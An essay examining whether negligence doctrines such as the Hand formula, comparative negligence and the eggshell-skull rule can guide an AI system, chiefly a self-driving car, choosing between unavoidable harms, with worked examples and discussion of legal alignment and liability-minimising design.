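# Liability doctrines as a guide to AI decisions when harm is unavoidable

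## Negligence law and the choice between unavoidable harms

Negligence law lets an injured person claim compensation from someone whose carelessness caused the injury. It is part of tort law, which covers wrongs between private persons. In common-law countries (England and those whose legal systems descend from England's), judges made most of these rules while deciding particular disputes. They had to work out who bears a loss when several people contributed to an accident, and what a wrongdoer owes to an unusually fragile victim. Their answers could also serve as instructions for an AI system that must choose between harms it cannot avoid. The usual example is a self-driving car that can no longer stop and may hit somebody whichever way it steers.

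Three rules matter most. Under the eggshell-skull rule, a wrongdoer must pay for the full injury even if the victim's hidden frailty made it far worse than anyone could have foreseen. Comparative negligence reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim who was at all at fault received nothing. The last clear chance rule lets a negligent victim recover in full if the defendant had the final opportunity to prevent the harm. All three rules apply only after a court has found the defendant negligent in the ordinary way.

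### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Nearly every American state uses this list, as Goldberg and Zipursky (2001) note in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*. The claimant must first show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure her. Drivers owe this duty to people on and beside the road. A defendant breaches the duty by failing to take reasonable care, for instance by reading a phone while driving.

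Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Some scholars treat these requirements as separate elements, making five in all, according to the UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site. Damage, the last element, means an actual loss. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may owe a fine, but no one has a negligence claim against her.

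The claimant only has to show that each element is more probable than not, a much lower bar than in a criminal trial. Reasonable care is an objective standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* illustrates this with the leading case, about a farmer whose hayrick was at risk of catching fire by itself. The farmer tried to reduce the danger, made it worse, and burned down a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable.

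Some activities fall under strict liability instead, where injurers pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) describes strict liability as the exception, used mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

### The Hand formula

The best-known answer to how much care is reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. On 4 January 1944, two men from a tug badly readjusted the mooring lines of a row of six barges in New York harbour. The row broke loose and drifted until one barge, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but the bargee, who was supposed to look after it, had gone ashore at five o'clock the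 previous afternoon, and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

Her owner wanted compensation for the loss. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had itself been careless in leaving the barge unattended, because that would cut what it could recover. Hand saw no general rule about absent bargees and proposed three variables instead: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Someone who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

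B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that careless mooring was to be expected in a crowded wartime harbour where barges moved constantly, and that it was fair to ask the owner to keep a man aboard during working hours, even though "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The barge's owner, the tug's owner and the tug's charterer therefore each bore a third of the loss from the sinking. The barge's owner recovered in full for the collision damage, which a bargee could not have prevented. In this first use of the formula, the court judged the victim's own care and divided the loss accordingly.

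Perry (2023) illustrates the arithmetic with a simple example in *Harmful Precautions*. A 10 per cent chance of a 1,000-dollar loss is an expected loss of 100 dollars, so a person who could have removed the danger for 50 dollars but did not was negligent. If spending 50 dollars would only have lowered the chance to 6 per cent, it would have reduced the expected loss by 40 dollars, so not taking the precaution was reasonable.

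Perry reports that courts in Australia, Canada, England, Ireland and Israel apply similar tests. The Third Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of US law, names the same three factors: the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*). The formula has less influence on actual trials than this suggests, because American judges do not normally include it in jury instructions.

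It also differs from minimising harm. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, imagines an accident that would cost 100. With no care, it has a 15 per cent chance of happening. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the chance to 10 per cent, while high care costs 6 and reduces it to 8 per cent. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives 15 for no care, 13 for moderate care and 14 for high care. Moderate care has the lowest total, although high care would lead to fewer accidents. The Hand formula, applied step by step, also stops at moderate care, because moving to high care costs 3 more and reduces the expected loss by only 2.

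### Unavoidable-harm cases and expected harm

In an unavoidable-harm case, every option open to the agent exposes someone to serious harm. Better engineering makes such cases rarer but does not eliminate them. Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a state from which every path the machine could take ends in a collision. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives the example of an automated car waiting at a traffic light, boxed in by other cars, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, the car could not avoid some kind of crash.

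A vehicle can also end up in a fatal collision that somebody else began. CBS News, in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), reported that a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and caused him to hit a driverless Waymo in the opposite lane. Such a collision still doesn't amount to a choice between victims.

Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, knew of no earlier published work on how highly automated vehicles ought to crash, and proposed that they start from expected harm. Expected harm is the sum, over everyone affected, of the probability of injury times its severity. For an option *a* that affects *n* people,

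H(a) = p₁(a) × s₁(a) + p₂(a) × s₂(a) + … + pₙ(a) × sₙ(a)

where p is a person's chance of injury under that option and s is how bad the injury would be. The decision rule is to take the option with the lowest H. Goodall's own version sums over possible outcomes of a trajectory instead of over people, which comes to the same thing as long as the severity of an outcome is the total of the injuries in it.

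The decision has to account for probabilities because the outcome of a manoeuvre is uncertain. In one of Goodall's examples, a bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, causing a moderate crash involving both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which will probably end in a severe crash but leaves a small chance of avoiding one altogether. Goodall considers calculating the probabilities the hardest technical task here and choosing the severities the hardest moral one.

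Goodall did not think that minimising overall damage was enough on its own. If severity is measured by repair bills, the car will hit the cheaper of two vehicles. If it is measured by injury, the car will hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, so people who paid for safety become the targets. Differences in frailty raise the same problem, because in crash data that Goodall cites, a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. Goodall's first-phase proposal combines the aim of minimising overall damage with a few widely accepted priorities, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury, and tells the vehicle to brake and evade when the rules do not determine what to do. In later phases, software would learn from human judgements of crashes within those limits, and would eventually explain its choices in ordinary language.

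Minimising risk has since become the normal aim of vehicle motion planning, but often in a narrower sense than Goodall's. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), recent planners count risk only from the automated vehicle's own perspective, and lowering that risk can raise the risk to other road users. Such a planner does not minimise expected harm as defined above, because the sum must include harm to everyone.

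### The running example

The numbers in this illustrative case are invented. A self-driving vehicle can no longer stop in time to avoid two people who have stepped into its lane against the signal. If it stays in lane, it hits both, and each has a 0.3 chance of dying. If it swerves, it misses them but hits one person waiting on the kerb, who has a 0.4 chance of dying. Nobody inside the vehicle is in danger either way. Death is the only harm counted, and it has a severity of 1.

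| Option | People hit | Chance of death for each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | Two, crossing against the signal | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Swerve | One, waiting on the kerb | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A vehicle that minimises expected harm swerves. Over a hundred such crashes, it would kill about 40 people, while one that always stayed in lane would kill about 60.

The figure of 0.6 is the average number of deaths, not the chance that somebody dies. That chance is 0.51 if the two pedestrians' fates are independent. If they live or die together, it is 0.3, which is lower than the 0.4 for swerving, although the expected number of deaths is still 0.6. A designer who wanted to minimise the greatest risk to any single person would also have the vehicle stay in lane, since 0.3 is less than 0.4. Minimising expected harm is therefore a choice among several ways of counting harm, even before fault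 is considered. A lawyer would also consider fault, because two of these people crossed against the signal and the third did nothing wrong.

Oddly, the Hand formula makes both choices negligent here. Suppose the vehicle stays in lane and the two pedestrians sue. Swerving would have placed almost no burden on the vehicle's owner and spared the pedestrians 0.6 expected deaths, so B is less than P × L and staying in lane was negligent. Now suppose the vehicle swerves and the person on the kerb sues. Staying in lane would also have placed almost no burden on the owner, and it would have spared this claimant 0.4 expected deaths, so swerving was negligent too. This happens because the usual formula compares the harm to the claimant with the burden on the defendant and leaves out everyone else.

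Perry's article addresses this omission. Suppose a bus driver can slow down at a cost of 50 dollars and spare pedestrians 500 dollars of expected harm. If the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and their delay costs patients the equivalent of 480 dollars, slowing down costs society 530 dollars, which is more than it saves. Perry would add such foreseeable harm to others to the burden side. In the running example, the burden of swerving then becomes 0.4 expected deaths against a benefit of 0.6, so reasonable care requires the swerve, and the amended formula agrees with expected-harm minimisation.

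Courts have reasoned this way, but Perry found very few such decisions. In one, a 1940 New Hampshire case, a power cable fell across a telephone line and caused a loud noise that injured a woman using her telephone. She argued that the power company should have hung wire baskets where the lines crossed. The court found that the baskets might have left live cables dangling over the street, a much greater danger to passers-by, and that the company had not been negligent. Perry also acknowledges a principled objection. On the conventional corrective-justice view, tort law exists to put right what one person did to another, and the interests of third parties are irrelevant.

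The example also treats the vehicle's speed, its brakes and its actions in the preceding seconds as fixed. Any accident has many earlier causes, and a court has to treat some of them as fixed. Anderson, in *The Missing Theory of Variable Selection*, asks why the court in *Carroll Towing* considered the missing bargee but ignored the design of the barge and whether the tanker could have kept clear. Choices made before the final swerve matter in practice, probably more than the swerve itself. As *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, decisions about emergency braking, following distance and how to pass cyclists already determine how much risk each kind of road user bears.

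### Paying afterwards and choosing beforehand

Legal rules can't simply be coded as instructions for an AI system, even though the Hand formula and the expected-harm sum both multiply a probability by a loss. A liability rule determines who pays, and how much, after harm has happened, but an AI system needs a rule for choosing an option beforehand.

A court looks back at one event, knowing who was hurt, and asks what this defendant owes this claimant. Because a claim requires damage, most of the risks that people run never reach court. If the vehicle swerves and the person on the kerb jumps clear, that person has no claim, however bad the choice was. The vehicle, by contrast, has to act while all three people are still unharmed, with only probabilities to go on.

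Economists of law reply that courts judge past conduct to influence future conduct. Perry explains that if drivers expect to pay for any harm that a modest precaution would have prevented, the risk to others becomes an equal risk of liability for themselves, so they take the precaution. The rule gives drivers a financial incentive but still leaves the decision to them. A programmer who writes the rule into a vehicle removes the driver's decision. The programmer also decides much earlier than a driver would, since the logic behind the swerve, as Goodall notes, dates from months or years before the crash. That logic then applies to every vehicle that runs the same software.

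Courts can also divide a financial loss between the parties. The owner of the *Anna C* lost a third of its claim for the sinking, and a court that found the two pedestrians half to blame could halve what they or their families received. The vehicle in the example can't divide the risk this way, because one side bears all of it whether the vehicle stays in its lane or swerves.

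## Why liability law is proposed as a source of decision rules

AI developers mostly write their own rules for how their systems should behave, in a document such as a model specification or "constitution", and train the systems to follow them. The public has little say in these rules. Some lawyers and computer scientists would rather start from law, which public institutions make and which judges have refined over centuries of real disputes. Law is an attractive source of rules for a vehicle that is bound to hit somebody because courts were dealing with road accidents long before self-driving cars existed. But those courts were deciding who should pay after an accident, which is a different question from whom a vehicle should hit.

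### Law as a public specification

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this approach under the name "legal alignment". In its simplest form, an AI system follows the rules that would bind a human in its position, whether or not those rules legally apply to software. For example, an agent that advertises a product makes no fraudulent claims, and one that builds a website respects copyright. In looser forms, developers borrow the methods judges use to interpret unclear rules, or copy legal structures such as a fiduciary's duty to act in another person's best interests.

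Proponents defend the use of liability law mainly on grounds of legitimacy. Citizens of a democracy can lobby legislators, comment on proposed regulations and sit on juries, but they have few comparable ways to influence a company's specification. Courts can also settle whether an act was lawful while people still disagree about whether it was right. This matters when harm is unavoidable, because the moral disagreement about such cases is deep and unlikely to end soon. *Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017) cites a 2009 survey of professional philosophers on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Of those who answered, 68 per cent would divert it, 8 per cent would not, and the rest gave neither answer.

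Law is also far more detailed than a typical specification. Developers' documents have traditionally been short, with few worked examples, although Kolt and colleagues note that they are getting longer. Courts test legal rules in disputes, and each decision can settle a point that the rule had left open. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) traces negligence law's standard of reasonable care to this common-law process. It draws on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought that law had to adapt to new experience and could not rely on logic alone.

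Lawyers who write about governing technology often share this confidence. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general common-law rules, which judges adjust case by case, usually cope with new technology better than statutes that target it. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, similarly expects English courts to handle AI-related harm by extending existing doctrines by analogy. But both are concerned with who is liable after harm occurs, and a doctrine that settles this well can still be of little use to a vehicle half a second before a collision.

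Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a lower bound, since law does not address many moral questions. They warn that perfect obedience can be undesirable, as with a self-driving car that would not exceed the speed limit even in a medical emergency. They also say that the field is not primarily concerned with allocating liability. In their standard examples, the system can do its job lawfully, because the advertising agent can tell the truth and the web-building agent can ask for permission. A vehicle in an unavoidable-harm case has no harmless option, so an instruction to obey the law may not determine which way it should steer. Using comparative negligence or the eggshell-skull rule to fill that gap would give law a larger role than Kolt and colleagues propose.

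### How rules and cases would reach a model

Most of this work concerns language-model agents. A language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and an agent uses such a model to take actions such as buying goods or writing code. Kolt and colleagues list several points at which developers could add law:

- They could put more statutes, judgments and compliance manuals into the text from which the model first learns, or repeat those documents so that they count for more.
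- In later training, when they reward outputs that fit a written specification, they could base that specification on legal rules.
- They could name the applicable laws in the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives whenever it runs.
- They could add a filter that checks each proposed action against legal sources and blocks the unlawful ones.

AI developers already use legal sources to some extent. The initial training text for models includes large collections of case law, some developers' specifications require models to comply with applicable law, and the AI company Anthropic borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for the first constitution of its model Claude.

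The agent would also have to know which jurisdiction's law applies. Kolt and colleagues suggest that it could use location data to look up the local rules. This is a practical inconvenience for copyright, but the results would be stranger for accidents. Neighbouring jurisdictions can treat a careless pedestrian quite differently, so a vehicle that took its decision rule from local doctrine might change whom it hits when it crosses a state line.

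Decided cases might help more than rules. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, develops this idea by comparing a model to a judge. A judge finds the pattern in past decisions and extends it to a new dispute. When the precedents support more than one answer, the judge uses principles such as justice or fairness to choose. A model likewise extends patterns from its training data, and developers then train it further to prefer some of the possible answers. In one such method, Constitutional AI, a model judges outputs against written principles, and developers use those judgements as the training signal.

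Written principles, however, are vague. A developer who tells a model to be just leaves it to work out what "just" means. Caputo would use decided cases to make the principles more specific, and researchers already have a technique for this, called case-based reasoning. They start from a few seed cases, and experts name a feature that might matter, such as the user's age. A language model writes variants that differ in that feature, people say what should happen in each, and a model can generalise from their answers. Caputo would rely less on the experts and have members of the public deliberate about the cases and give their reasons. The method is attractive in a divided society because people who disagree about principles can still agree about an outcome.

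Reasoning from cases has a known weakness, which Caputo describes by drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Any two cases are similar in countless ways and different in countless others, so a set of cases can't by itself show which similarities matter. Caputo concludes that developers need both principles and cases.

Researchers could build such a collection for crashes by taking the two pedestrians who crossed against the signal, varying their share of fault from zero to 100 per cent, and asking people at each step whether the vehicle should swerve into the person on the kerb. They could not take the answers from law reports, because a typical negligence judgment contains the facts, a finding of fault and a sum of money. A model trained on thousands of these judgments might predict very well what the pedestrians would recover in damages, but it would have almost no examples of a court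 choosing between them and the person on the kerb.

### What courts have tested

Litigants have challenged negligence doctrine for two centuries, appeal courts have revised it, and most common-law jurisdictions have abandoned contributory negligence. No company's specification has received comparable scrutiny. But this scrutiny tested the doctrine as a set of rules for compensation. The parties argued over whether the person who suffered a loss should bear it or someone else should pay for it, and critics judged the rules by whether the resulting payments were fair.

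The cases rarely involved a choice between potential victims. Perry found very few decisions in which a court weighed the danger to third parties. One was the New Hampshire dispute over wire baskets.

Courts' mistakes are also easier to correct than a vehicle's. If a trial court sets an award too low, the claimant can appeal and the defendant can pay the difference. If a doctrine is unfair, a later court or a legislature can replace it, and the people who lost under it have lost money. If a vehicle uses the same doctrine to decide whom to steer towards, no appeal can correct its errors. So although the long record of litigation is good evidence about how to divide losses, it is weak evidence about how to distribute danger.

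A designer can directly use court findings about conduct. To decide whether a driver breached the duty of care, a court must work out what a careful driver would have done, such as keeping a greater distance or slowing down in fog. The eggshell-skull rule, comparative negligence and last clear chance are harder to use because they apply only after a court has made such a finding.

Suppose a jury finds that a driver was careless, that the pedestrian was half to blame, and that her loss comes to $1 million. Under comparative negligence she receives $500,000. The driver still breached a duty to her and should have driven differently. The reduction determines how much of the loss she bears, but it doesn't make hitting her half as bad or give any driver permission to do so. A designer who treats the reduction as a reason to expose her to more risk is misusing a rule meant for dividing the loss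 after a wrong has occurred.

Because courts reduce their damages, careless people have a weaker claim to money than careful ones. Whether they also have a weaker claim to physical safety is a separate moral question, which courts did not have to answer to divide the damages. A defender of turning the doctrine into a decision rule could reply that somebody will be hurt in any case, but that does not settle the question.

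### Rules for citizens and rules for officials

*Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984) distinguishes conduct rules, which guide the public, from decision rules, which guide the officials who judge the public. These terms can mislead. An engineer would call an instruction for choosing between braking and swerving a decision rule, but in Dan-Cohen's terms it is a conduct rule, because it guides the driver and not the judge. "Rules for citizens" and "rules for officials" are safer terms.

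The idea goes back at least to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who observed that "Let no man steal" and an order to judges to hang convicted thieves are separate laws for different audiences. Bentham thought the order to judges implied the prohibition, and some later theorists concluded that a single set of rules could both guide the public and instruct judges. Dan-Cohen rejects that conclusion with a thought experiment in which the public and officials live in separate soundproof rooms, so lawmakers can send each group a different message.

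Dan-Cohen's first example is duress, the defence of someone who committed a crime under threat. Lawmakers want people to resist threats, so they tell the public's room only that the crime is forbidden. They also think it unfair to punish someone for yielding to pressure that the judge might have yielded to as well, so they tell the officials' room not to punish such people. In the real world, each group can overhear what the other is told, and knowing about the defence may weaken the prohibition. Dan-Cohen infers that policy, not logic, determines whether the two sets of rules match. Lawmakers therefore need reasons to make them match, though they often have good ones, such as protecting people's expectations.

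The same experiment applies to comparative negligence. The officials hear that they should reduce an award by the claimant's share of the fault. Pedestrians hear that they should wait for the signal, and drivers hear that they should take reasonable care around everyone, including people who don't wait. A lawmaker could also tell drivers that careless pedestrians matter less, but would have to defend that as a rule for drivers, because the instruction to the officials doesn't imply it. The vehicle-design principles that some engineers draw from the duty of care avoid this problem because that duty was always addressed to drivers.

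Dan-Cohen limits his claims to criminal law, though he thinks the distinction holds more widely. Duff, in *Rule-Violations and Wrongdoings*, also finds it in morality, where some considerations guide action and others, such as excuses, guide how people judge an action afterwards. The distinction fits tort law less neatly, because the prospect of paying damages is also partly meant to guide drivers. But it is meant to make them take more care, which is different from telling them how to rank potential victims.

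AI systems make it more important to distinguish rules addressed to officials from rules addressed to the public. Dan-Cohen argues that real societies partly separate the two, because some messages are more likely to reach officials than the public. Few drivers could explain how a court apportions fault, and even fewer think about it while braking. But a model trained on large collections of case law has learned both kinds of rules. Unless its developers mark which rules are for courts, it may treat a rule about awarding damages as guidance for its own conduct.

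### Minimising liability

A cruder way to get a decision rule from liability law is to ignore the legal reasoning and have the system choose whichever option it predicts will cost its manufacturer the least in damages. Casey predicts that profit-maximising firms will build roughly this. He models the firm on Holmes's "bad man", who cares nothing for ethical rules but wants to avoid paying money or going to jail.

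In Casey's example, whom an autonomous vehicle harms depends on the liability rule. Five teenagers chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars, and the vehicle can't stop. It can either hit them or swerve so hard that it overturns with one passenger inside. Under strict liability, the vehicle swerves because one payout is cheaper than five. Under contributory negligence, it hits all five teenagers because they were careless and so recover nothing, while the passenger would still have a claim.

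Expected liability has almost the same form as expected harm. For an option *a*,

L(a) = p₁(a) × q₁(a) × D₁(a) + … + pₙ(a) × qₙ(a) × Dₙ(a)

where p is the chance of injury, as before, D is the full value of the claim for that injury, and q is the share of it that the firm expects to pay, given the victim's own fault and the chance that no claim succeeds. Minimising L is guaranteed to match minimising expected harm only if q is the same for everyone and damages rise in proportion to severity. Casey draws a similar contrast with the Hand formula, which is meant to reflect the costs of an accident to society. The firm's version includes only the costs that will reach the firm.

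The running example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that a death costs the firm 1 million dollars and that only the victims' own fault can reduce what it owes.

| Liability rule | Expected cost of staying in lane | Expected cost of swerving | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no reduction for fault | $600,000 | $400,000 | Swerve |
| Comparative negligence, pedestrians half at fault | $300,000 | $400,000 | Stay in lane |
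| Contributory negligence | $0 | $400,000 | Stay in lane |

The expected number of deaths is 0.6 for staying and 0.4 for swerving in every row.

Even apart from fault, damages are a poor measure of harm. They compensate for losses, so a survivor who needs decades of nursing care can have a larger claim than the family of someone who died at the scene. Suppose a death costs the firm 1 million dollars and a lifelong injury costs it 4 million. A vehicle programmed to minimise liability would then choose a manoeuvre that is certain to kill someone over one with a 30 per cent chance of causing a lifelong injury, because the expected cost of the first is 1 million dollars and that of the second is 1.2 million.

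Awards also usually reflect lost earnings, so they tend to be higher for a well-paid victim than for a poor or retired one. Casey's strict liability calculation assumes that the payouts are about equal. If the claim for the person on the kerb were more than one and a half times the claim for each pedestrian, staying in lane would be cheaper even under strict liability.

The doctrine does not require drivers to do this. After finding a breach, courts use a claimant's earnings and care costs to work out what that claimant has lost. Drivers owe the duty of care to rich and poor alike, and it is hard to imagine a judge accepting that a driver took reasonable care by aiming for the person whose injuries would cost less in damages. Dan-Cohen reports an argument by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that a fine and a tax may take the same amount of money, but only the fine implies that the payer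 broke a rule. A system that minimises expected damages treats them as a tax on injuring people. As an alternative, Kolt and colleagues discuss designing AI systems to accept law as a standard for their conduct instead of merely trying to avoid sanctions.

Casey concludes that citizens who dislike what the machines do should change the liability rules until the profitable choice is also the ethical one. He doesn't defend the outcomes in his example. His prediction about firms is less well supported. He cites Tesla's practice of tying Autopilot's speed closely to the legal limit, but a cautious engineer might do that anyway.

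His essay also opens with an episode that counts against his argument. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive implied that the company's future cars would save their occupants even if that meant killing pedestrians. The press coverage was so hostile that the company claimed within days that reporters had misquoted him. Bad publicity made it retreat without any court ordering it to pay. Casey mentions media backlash in a footnote as one of several factors that would complicate the firm's calculation, but for a choice this rare and shocking, the backlash could easily outweigh the damages.

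### Judging a system by its accident rate

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that courts judge an AI system by its record instead of by a single choice. A system would count as negligent if its injury rate were higher than the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same activity. For driving, the measure could be accidents per mile. Diamantis thinks a purely human benchmark would be too lenient, because AI should outperform people at many tasks, and a purely AI benchmark often won't work, because there are too few systems to compare.

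In an invented example, human drivers cause 4 accidents per million miles and existing AI drivers cause 1. When AI systems drive a tenth of all miles, the combined rate is 3.7, and a new system that causes 3 accidents per million miles passes. Once AI systems drive half the miles, the combined rate is 2.5 and the same system fails. Diamantis regards this tightening of the benchmark as an advantage.

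A firm whose system passes would not be liable, even for a crash that looks indefensible on its own. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, an interview about a draft of the article, Diamantis confirmed that a firm would not be liable if its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided that the system caused fewer accidents than the baseline. Under the Hand formula, a court could find the vehicle in the running example negligent whichever way it went. Diamantis's test avoids this problem because the court would evaluate the fleet's overall policy and would not have to decide whether one vehicle should have swerved.

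For the same reason, the proposal gives a designer little help with that decision. Unavoidable-harm cases are a tiny part of driving, so a firm could adopt either policy without noticeably changing its accident rate. Which policy is better also depends on what the court counts. Staying in lane and swerving each produce one accident, but swerving is better if the court counts deaths or the number of people struck, which is one instead of two.

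Diamantis expects the standard to encourage firms to release every algorithm that makes people safer overall, and no others. That would follow if accidents were about equally serious from one system to the next. But a fleet with half as many collisions and twice as many deaths would pass a test based on accident frequency. Such a test also counts a collision that bruises a healthy adult the same as one that kills a frail pensioner.

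## The eggshell-skull rule: victims who are unusually vulnerable

Under the eggshell-skull rule, a careless driver pays for every fracture of a victim with brittle bones. The rule applies in all American jurisdictions, according to Calandrillo and Buehler's economic critique, *Eggshell Economics* (2013). It even covers frailty that victims brought on themselves. In a 1911 New York case, a negligent taxi driver hit an alcoholic, who died in hospital of a condition linked to alcoholism. The court upheld additional damages, although the drinking would probably have killed him early anyway.

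If a vehicle had to follow the rule when choosing whom to hit, it isn't obvious how that would affect frail people or those standing next to them.

### How the rule developed

The Wisconsin Supreme Court case *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891) arose from a classroom incident in February 1889. George Putney, who was not quite twelve, kicked fourteen-year-old Andrew Vosburg just below the knee. Vosburg had hurt the same leg in a sledding accident a month earlier, and the kick left him permanently disabled. A jury found that Putney had meant no harm but awarded Vosburg $2,500.

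Putney's lawyers had wanted the jury to limit the damages to what a boy might have expected from such a kick. The trial judge refused, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed, holding that a wrongdoer is liable for all injuries that result directly from the wrongful act, whether or not he could have foreseen them. But the court set aside Vosburg's award and ordered a new trial, because a doctor had told the jury that the kick caused the inflammation without taking the earlier wound into account. Calandrillo and Buehler leave out the new trial when they describe the court as holding Putney liable for all the damage. The case was also about battery, an intentional and unlawful touching, though the court stated the rule for torts in general.

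The image of the thin skull first appeared in an English negligence case, *Dulieu v. White & Sons* (1901). A carelessly driven horse van crashed into a pub, and the shock made the pregnant woman behind the bar seriously ill and caused her to give birth prematurely. According to the judgment, a defendant can't defeat a claim by showing that the victim would have suffered less without "an unusually thin skull or an unusually weak heart".

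English judges had to reconsider the eggshell-skull rule after *The Wagon Mound* (1961). There the Privy Council, a London court that heard appeals from much of the Commonwealth, held that defendants are liable only for damage of a kind they could reasonably have foreseen. Tay's *Foreseeability and the "Egg-Shell Skull" Cases* (1963) describes how Lord Parker, the Lord Chief Justice, reconciled the two rules in *Smith v. Leech Brain* (1962). Smith's job was to lower articles into a tank of molten material. A piece of it spat out and burned his lip, where the tissue was already pre-malignant. The burn turned into cancer and he died.

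Smith's employers had been negligent, but they could hardly have expected a burnt lip to kill a man. Lord Parker held that it was enough that they could have foreseen a burn. The damage the burn then did depended on Smith's own constitution, and the employers were liable for all of it. Tay concludes that the eggshell rule concerns the measure of damages and does not make anyone liable for an unforeseeable kind of injury, although other writers at the time disagreed.

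On Tay's reading, the rule does not require anyone to take more care. Smith's employers should have protected every worker from the molten metal, regardless of the condition of Smith's lip. His cancer only affected how much they owed in damages.

Known frailty, however, can change what reasonable care requires. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2015) cites *Paris v. Stepney Borough Council* (1951) for the point that losing the sight of one eye is much worse for a man who has only one good eye. The employer knew about the worker's eye but had not given him goggles. The House of Lords held that the employer owed him more protection than his fully sighted colleagues. This rule applies to conduct before an accident, unlike the eggshell rule.

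### Crumbling skulls

A defendant does not have to pay for harm that the victim would have suffered anyway. Canadian courts call this the "crumbling skull" rule. Courthouse Libraries BC's *Thin skull & crumbling skull* explains that the rule applies when the victim's condition was already unstable, and the defendant pays only for the additional damage.

The leading case is *Athey v. Leonati* (1996), which McInnes analyses in *Causation in Tort Law*. Jon Athey, a 43-year-old body-shop manager with a weak back, was in two car accidents within three months. By autumn he had recovered enough for his doctor to recommend regular exercise. While warming up at a gym he felt a pop in his lower back, and he later needed surgery for a herniated disc. The trial judge attributed 25 per cent of the injury to the accidents and awarded him that share of his damages.

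The Supreme Court of Canada awarded Athey full damages. The accidents had materially contributed to the injury, and a weakness that only made him more susceptible did not justify reducing the award. The defendants also argued that something else would eventually have triggered the same injury. Justice Major accepted the logic but found no evidence of a measurable risk that the disc would have herniated without the accidents, so he applied the thin-skull rule rather than the crumbling-skull rule. A century earlier, Putney's lawyers had similarly argued that the kick only hastened a disease already active in Vosburg's bone.

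Courts reduce damages according to the likelihood that the claimant would have suffered the same loss anyway. If a back injury cost a claimant 100,000 dollars, and he already had a 30 per cent chance of suffering that loss, the defendant would pay 70,000 dollars. A claimant whose back was equally weak but would have remained stable would receive the full 100,000.

### Full liability and average harm

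The eggshell rule can look harsh in a single case, but it makes injurers pay the right amount on average. Suppose that a certain kind of collision costs 1 victim in 100 a total of 500,000 dollars and costs everyone else 10,000. The mean harm is

0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 500,000 = 14,900

An injurer who pays each victim's actual loss pays 14,900 dollars on average. If courts capped liability at the typical victim's loss of 10,000 dollars, injurers would pay for only about two thirds of the harm they cause, and they would take too few precautions. For example, a precaution that costs 120 dollars and removes a 1 per cent chance of this collision is worth taking, because it prevents 149 dollars of expected harm. But it would save an injurer with capped liability only 100 dollars in expected payments, so the injurer would not take it.

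Capping damages at the average loss makes injurers pay too little on average, because they still pay less when the victim is robust but no longer pay more when the victim is frail. *Forms of comparative negligence*, a textbook supplement from Stanford University Press, gives an example in which a quarter of people have thin skulls and would lose 400 dollars in an accident, half have average skulls and would lose 250, and a quarter have thick skulls and would lose 100. The mean loss is 250 dollars, but with a cap at 250, the injurer's expected payment falls to 212.50.

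Calandrillo and Buehler attribute the basic argument to Shavell and to the judge and scholar Richard Posner, who hold that damages should equal actual harm. The eggshell rule and expected-harm minimisation also agree on this point. The expected-harm sum includes rare and terrible injuries at their full severity, weighted by how often they happen, and so do the damages an injurer pays over the long run under the eggshell rule.

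### The case for a foreseeability limit

Calandrillo and Buehler accept that full liability works for injurers who know how much harm to expect, but they doubt that most people know this. In their example, a dog bite costs 90 per cent of victims 100 dollars and the other 10 per cent, who are unusually vulnerable, 10,000 dollars, for an average of 1,090 dollars. The owner can make a bite less likely by driving the dog somewhere quieter for its walk.

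| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of a bite | Total cost at the true average of $1,090 | Total cost if every bite cost $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 30% | $327 | $30 |
| Moderate | $10 | 10% | $119 | $20 |
| High | $20 | 5% | $74.50 | $25 |

An owner who knows the true average cost of a bite takes high care, while one who assumes that every bite costs 100 dollars takes moderate care. The eggshell rule can't improve the second owner's behaviour because she has never considered that she might owe 10,000 dollars.

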